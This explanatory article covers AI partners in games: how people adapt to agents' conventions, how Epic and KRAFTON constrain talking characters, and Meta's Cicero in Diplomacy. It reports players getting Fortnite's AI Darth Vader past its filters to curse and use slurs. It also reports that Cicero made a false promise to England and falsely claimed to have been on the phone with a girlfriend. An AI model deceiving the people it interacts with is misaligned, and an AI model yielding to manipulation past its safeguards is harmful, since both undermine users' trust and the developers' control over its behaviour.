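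People's error rate fell from 18.8% in the first third of their cards to 12.6% in the last third with one type of partner, and from 14.6% to 10.7% with another. The partners' own error rates hardly changed, so most of the improvement came from the people. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made fewer errors at first but adapted less. Its error rate fell from 9.5% to 9.4% with the first type of partner and from 10.0% to 7.2% with the second.

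Practice with a trained agent has had less effect. In *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (2026), 23 people played 20 rounds of Overcooked with the same learned partner. They delivered a growing share of the dishes themselves, but the team's scores did not improve significantly. Pairs of people improved steadily over the same number of rounds. The researchers suggest that the agent could do most of the work alone, which hid whatever the people learned. They meant the experiment as a demonstration of their software, so it is only modest evidence against the value of practice. It may be more useful for judging whether such a partner leaves a person a worthwhile part.

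The agent could do some of the adapting instead. In *CooT* (2025), 36 people played eight consecutive rounds with each of four agents, one of which adjusted to its partner based on earlier rounds. Half of the participants chose that agent as their favourite, twice the share expected by chance. Mutual adjustment doesn't always succeed, though. In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions -- just not with each other* (2026), people developed shared conventions with other people, and GPT-5 did so with other instances of itself, but people and GPT-5 did not develop them together.

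Even when practice works, a commercial game may not offer enough of it. Suppose a player needs to see an unfamiliar signal ten times to work out what it means, and it comes up twice a match. Five matches with the same agent would be enough, but a player who joins for one match as a substitute will see the signal only twice. Retraining can also change what the signal means, and regular players would then have to unlearn the old meaning before learning the new one.

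A studio could publish its agent's conventions, as Hanabi players do, but it would first have to discover them. Fukushima and Puphal's method can help by showing in which situations an agent's plays succeed more often than the literal information predicts. Removing an unwanted convention may be harder. When they stopped an off-belief agent from playing cards in one such situation, its score barely fell, because some of the blocked plays reappeared in other situations. Blocking several situations together lowered the score by 1.84 points, whereas the losses from blocking each one separately added up to 0.77. If a designer forbids one confusing signal, the agent may therefore convey the same thing in other ways, which players will then have to learn.

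## How are manners specified for game characters that talk?

A character that talks needs no private code of signals, but it can be rude or dishonest in words as well as in play. Developers now often build such characters on large language models, and they have several ways to govern what the characters say:

| Control | When it takes effect | What it might do |
|---|---|---|
| The model's general training | Before the studio uses the model | Make hateful replies unlikely in any role |
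| Written instructions for the role | Whenever the character replies | Describe a grumpy innkeeper who never discusses politics |
| Filters | Before the model receives a player's words, or before the player hears the reply | Replace an offensive reply with a refusal |
| Controls for players and parents | Before or after a conversation | Turn the feature off, or report a reply |

Sophy's collision penalties shaped its policy over days of training, whereas a written instruction leaves the trained model unchanged and is part of the text from which the model produces each reply. A studio can therefore rewrite the instruction in minutes. It can also include norms that nobody knows how to express as a formula, such as "be menacing but never cruel".

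However, the model still has to interpret those words, and an instruction has no numerical weight. A designer can calculate how many metres of progress would offset Sophy's collision penalty, but not how much menace the model will give up to be a little less cruel. Sophy found loopholes itself during training, whereas players look for a talking character's loopholes after release.

### Darth Vader in Fortnite

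Epic Games added a talking Darth Vader to its shooter Fortnite on 16 May 2025. Players could recruit him by defeating him, and their whole team could then take turns speaking to him. According to Epic Games' *This Will Be a Day Long Remembered* (2025), Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash model generated his replies, and a model from the speech company ElevenLabs voiced them as the late James Earl Jones, with his estate's permission. Epic called the feature experimental.

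Players got Vader to swear that same day. Game File's *AI Darth Vader curses in Fortnite, prompting Epic to rush some clean-up* reported that when one player cursed at him, he cursed back. According to GamesRadar+'s *Fortnite adds a generative AI Darth Vader*, Epic said it had released a hotfix, a quick change to a live game, within 30 minutes. This was far faster than Sony AI could have retrained Sophy. But Kotaku reported that after Epic had patched out expletives, players still found ways to get Vader to use slurs.

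In one clip, Vader appeared to use an anti-gay slur. Epic replied that he had been answering a prompt about "carcinogens", and that it had changed the character so that he should not respond that way again. Epic made the change despite having an explanation, presumably because a short clip can spread without its context.

Other replies were harder to classify. When asked whether he spoke Spanish, Vader called it "a useful tongue for smugglers and spice-traders". A galactic villain might say this, and it contains no forbidden word, but some Spanish speakers could reasonably find it insulting. He also told a player standing near an officially licensed Jeep that he saw "little purpose in it". That reply harmed nobody, but the carmaker may have disliked it.

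Epic told Game File that it had released Vader with instructions and filters to prevent replies that broke its Community Rules or could harm players. Someone who examined the game's code found prohibitions on romantic and sexual language, politics and negative body image, among other things. The feature was off for children until a parent or guardian consented. If a player mentioned mental health, Vader recommended professional help while staying in character. Sabarwal's *You can now talk to Darth Vader in Fortnite* quotes him as saying that the Force "cannot cure every ill".

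Vader would also leave the team if a player repeatedly tried to make him break his instructions, and that player could not recruit him again during the session. This makes each player less likely to succeed, but with many players, some attempts are still likely to work, and a single recording is enough to embarrass the studio. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of working. A player who can try 100 times succeeds at least once with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. If Vader leaves after five attempts, the chance falls to about 5%, but if a thousand people each make five attempts, about 49 of them will still succeed.

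### What Epic requires of other creators

Epic has since given a similar tool to outside creators who build their own games, called islands, inside Fortnite. Epic Games' *Bring NPCs to Life with AI-Powered Conversations* (2026) introduced it for testing in April 2026, and creators could publish islands with talking characters from 30 July.

A creator describes the character in a personality prompt. Epic Games' *Developing Personas Overview in Unreal Editor for Fortnite* recommends writing short, specific descriptions with sample dialogue and repeating essential details. The prompt can also include constraints, such as a limit of ten words per reply.

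Epic added a rule for these characters, number 1.22, which forbids creators to:

- create a persona designed to give medical or mental health guidance;
- create a persona that acts as a date, romantic partner or other intimate companion;
- try to get around Epic's safety systems.

Breaking the rule can lead to an account ban. The character must also suit the island's age rating. Epic Games' *Fortnite Developer Rules* (2026) allow mild profanity if it is not frequent, and prohibit all hateful or discriminatory language. They don't define "mild" or "frequent", so these are soft norms, much like "adequate racing room".

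Rule 1.22 applies to what creators design, so it covers only part of what a character may say. If a player persuades a baker character to recommend a medicine, the creator has probably not broken the rule, because the creator did not make a persona "designed to" give medical guidance. The model and its filters have to prevent that reply.

Those layers can work against each other. In a bug report on Epic's forum, *[persona] Can't prevent AI from NOT addressing the player*, a creator describes telling a character not to address the player. The model called the player "unknown user" anyway, which in the game triggered the moderation system. That system replaced the reply with a statement that the character was not there to talk about such things. A player who had said nothing improper would probably have taken this as a rebuke. The creator's editing tool did not show the moderation warning,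 so testing the prompt there would not have revealed the problem.

Epic has tightened its control over some of its own characters. By July 2026, it had prepared voices and personalities for 36 of them, according to Epic Games' *Publish Islands with LLM Conversations Starting July 30* (2026). Creators cannot edit 17 of these, including Peely. Epic doesn't currently support talking characters on islands made for brands.

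Epic Games' *LLM Conversations in Unreal Editor for Fortnite* explains that players can report a reply, which sends Epic a text log of the conversation. Epic does not otherwise store transcripts. This protects players' privacy, but it also prevents Epic from searching old conversations for misconduct that nobody reported. A child who receives bad advice from a friendly character may not realise there is anything to report.

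Creators may also need to retest a prompt when the model changes, because the same instruction, such as "be a little rude", may produce different behavior with a new model. In April 2026, their characters used Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite through Google's cloud service. Epic now says it hosts the models itself, so it has probably switched to a different one.

### PUBG Ally

The South Korean company KRAFTON has built PUBG Ally, a talking AI teammate for its shooter PUBG: Battlegrounds, in which players fight until one team is left. A public test of Ally began on 17 June 2026 and ran for about two weeks. Each player teamed up with an Ally against other pairs of one person and one AI, as TechRadar's *Forget NPCs, now we have CPCs* (2026) describes.

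KRAFTON's developers explained the design in an interview with the chip company NVIDIA, which supplied some of the technology. Software on the player's computer turns speech into text for a small language model. The model acts when the player speaks or something happens in the match. It first retrieves the facts it needs from the game as text, such as "HP 78%, inside the safe zone". It then produces speech, an action or both.

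A scripted behaviour tree carries out the action. It also handles movement, aiming and immediate reactions in combat, because the language model would be too slow. Talking to Ally therefore shouldn't improve its aim. Programmers can limit its aim directly, but the developers gave no figures for its accuracy or reaction time, so outsiders can't tell whether its fights with people are fair. The teams are at least even, because every pair has an Ally.

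Most of the limits KRAFTON describes concern the teammate, Ally. It plays on only one map, and a fixed list defines which items it can use, which it can only recognise and which do not exist. It must treat the facts it gets from the game as the only truth about the current match. This should stop it from promising ammunition it doesn't have, which would annoy the player more than an occasional rude remark.

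KRAFTON first wrote these limits as instructions for a larger model, then trained the small model to reproduce the larger model's replies, a method called distillation. Because the small model learned the limits through training, they are harder to change. Its knowledge can also go out of date. tbreak's *PUBG's New AI Teammate Is Live* notes that Ally might not understand equipment added in a recent update.

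The developers described no separate code of conduct towards opponents. In the test, players could use voice chat only with their Ally, which prevented verbal abuse between teams. If KRAFTON lets Ally speak to opponents, it will have to decide whether Ally may taunt them or lie about its location.

Before the public test, KRAFTON rented internet cafés and had more than 1,000 players complete about 40,000 matches. Inven Global's *'AI PUBG Teammate' Raised Through Tens of Thousands of Matches* reports that the company first scored versions of the "good teammate" with a weighted sum of dialogue and action metrics, but the testers' rankings differed greatly from those based on this score. KRAFTON then kept adjusting the weights to match what players valued.

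Suppose version A scores 9 for dialogue and 5 for action, and version B scores 6 and 7. With equal weights, A wins by 7 to 6.5. If testers prefer B, the company can make B score higher by giving action more than 60% of the weight. But if the testers prefer B because it shares its bandages, changing the weights hides that the measure leaves out generosity.

Players said they valued quick replies, and several liked that Ally remembered their favourite weapons and landing places from earlier matches. One player had asked it to look out for a particular rifle, and in later matches it did so without being asked. KRAFTON reported these findings from tests held before the public one. When the public test opened, Inven Global was still unsure whether Ally would react naturally in combat and whether slow or faulty voice recognition would disrupt play.

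KRAFTON's AI chief, Lee Kang-wook, said the hardest technical problem was controlling speech and action together without conflict. An Ally that says "I'll cover you" and then runs off to collect a helmet lets its partner down, even if its speech is polite.

### Cicero and the game that permits lying

Researchers at Meta faced a harder version of this problem with Cicero, an agent for the board game Diplomacy. The game's seven players negotiate in private, then write their orders in secret and reveal them at the same time. No agreement is binding, and the rules permit lying, so a player can betray an ally and still be a good sport.

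Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues (2022) describe the agent Cicero in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*. In 40 anonymous online games, Cicero scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of people who had played more than one game.

Cicero's messages depended on its planned moves. A planning system predicted every player's moves from the board and the conversations so far, and chose Cicero's move. It also selected a plausible move for the message's recipient that would suit Cicero. A language model then wrote a message to fit this pair of moves, which the researchers called intents. If Cicero, playing France, planned to support a German army's attack on Belgium, it might offer Germany that support and suggest the attack. Filters removed messages that were nonsensical, did not fit the intents or would weaken Cicero's position.

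The researchers therefore held Cicero to a stricter standard than the game does. They explained that basing messages on its real plans made it as honest as possible and helped it coordinate, but risked revealing an attack to its victims. The filters reduced that risk by letting Cicero keep quiet. True statements that left out the most important fact could still badly mislead a player.

Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2024) argued in *AI deception* that Cicero had deceived people despite this design. In one of their examples, Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany to move into the North Sea. It then told England it would defend England if anyone invaded there. Once England was convinced, Cicero told Germany it was ready to attack. Park and colleagues call this premeditated deception. In another game, Cicero went offline for ten minutes, and when a player asked where it had been, it claimed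 to have been on the phone with its girlfriend.

Mike Lewis, one of Cicero's creators, had said that it was designed never to backstab intentionally. He said its messages matched what it planned at the time, but it sometimes changed its plans later. When the criticism was widely reported in 2024, Meta added that Cicero was purely a research project and that the company had no plans to use the work in its products.

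Lewis's defence covers an honest change of plan but not a false promise made as part of an attack. It isn't always possible to tell from the messages alone which happened, because the same words could express a real plan or a trick. Settling the North Sea case would require knowing which moves Cicero was planning when it reassured England. Its offer was also conditional, and a system that matches messages to planned moves may not handle a promise about what it would do if somebody else attacked. The remark about a girlfriend wasn't about a move, so the intents could not have prevented it.

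Cicero could break a promise even if its messages matched its plans when it sent them, because it planned again as the conversation continued. Unlike a person who makes a promise, it did not take on a reason to keep to its plan. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that it did not consider how its messages would affect its relationships over a whole game. If keeping an agreement were worth 10 points and a new chance to attack were worth 12, Cicero would have no reason to refuse the attack. A 3-point penalty for breaking a promise would change that choice, but the system would first have to recognise which messages were promises.

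Cicero's success seems to come from strategy rather than deception. Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) ran about two dozen further games for *More Victories, Less Cooperation* and found that Cicero consistently outplayed people strategically but struggled with both deception and persuasion.

### What the developers left to the model

The three characters left different decisions to a language model:

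| Character | What the developers fixed | What they left to the language model |
|---|---|---|
| Darth Vader | The role, forbidden topics and filters | How insulting a villain may be within those limits |
| PUBG Ally | The map, the items, the source of its facts and its combat reflexes | What the player wants, when to help and what to say |
| Cicero | The planned moves that each message had to fit | The wording, and any talk unrelated to those moves |

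A studio can check some of these decisions automatically. If Ally says it has 24 bullets, a program can compare that with the game's count. If Cicero says it will move to Belgium, a program can compare the message with Cicero's plan at the time and its final order, which would distinguish a lie from a later change of plan. There is no such record for Vader's remark about Spanish, so a person has to decide whether it was a villain's joke or an insult to the player who asked.
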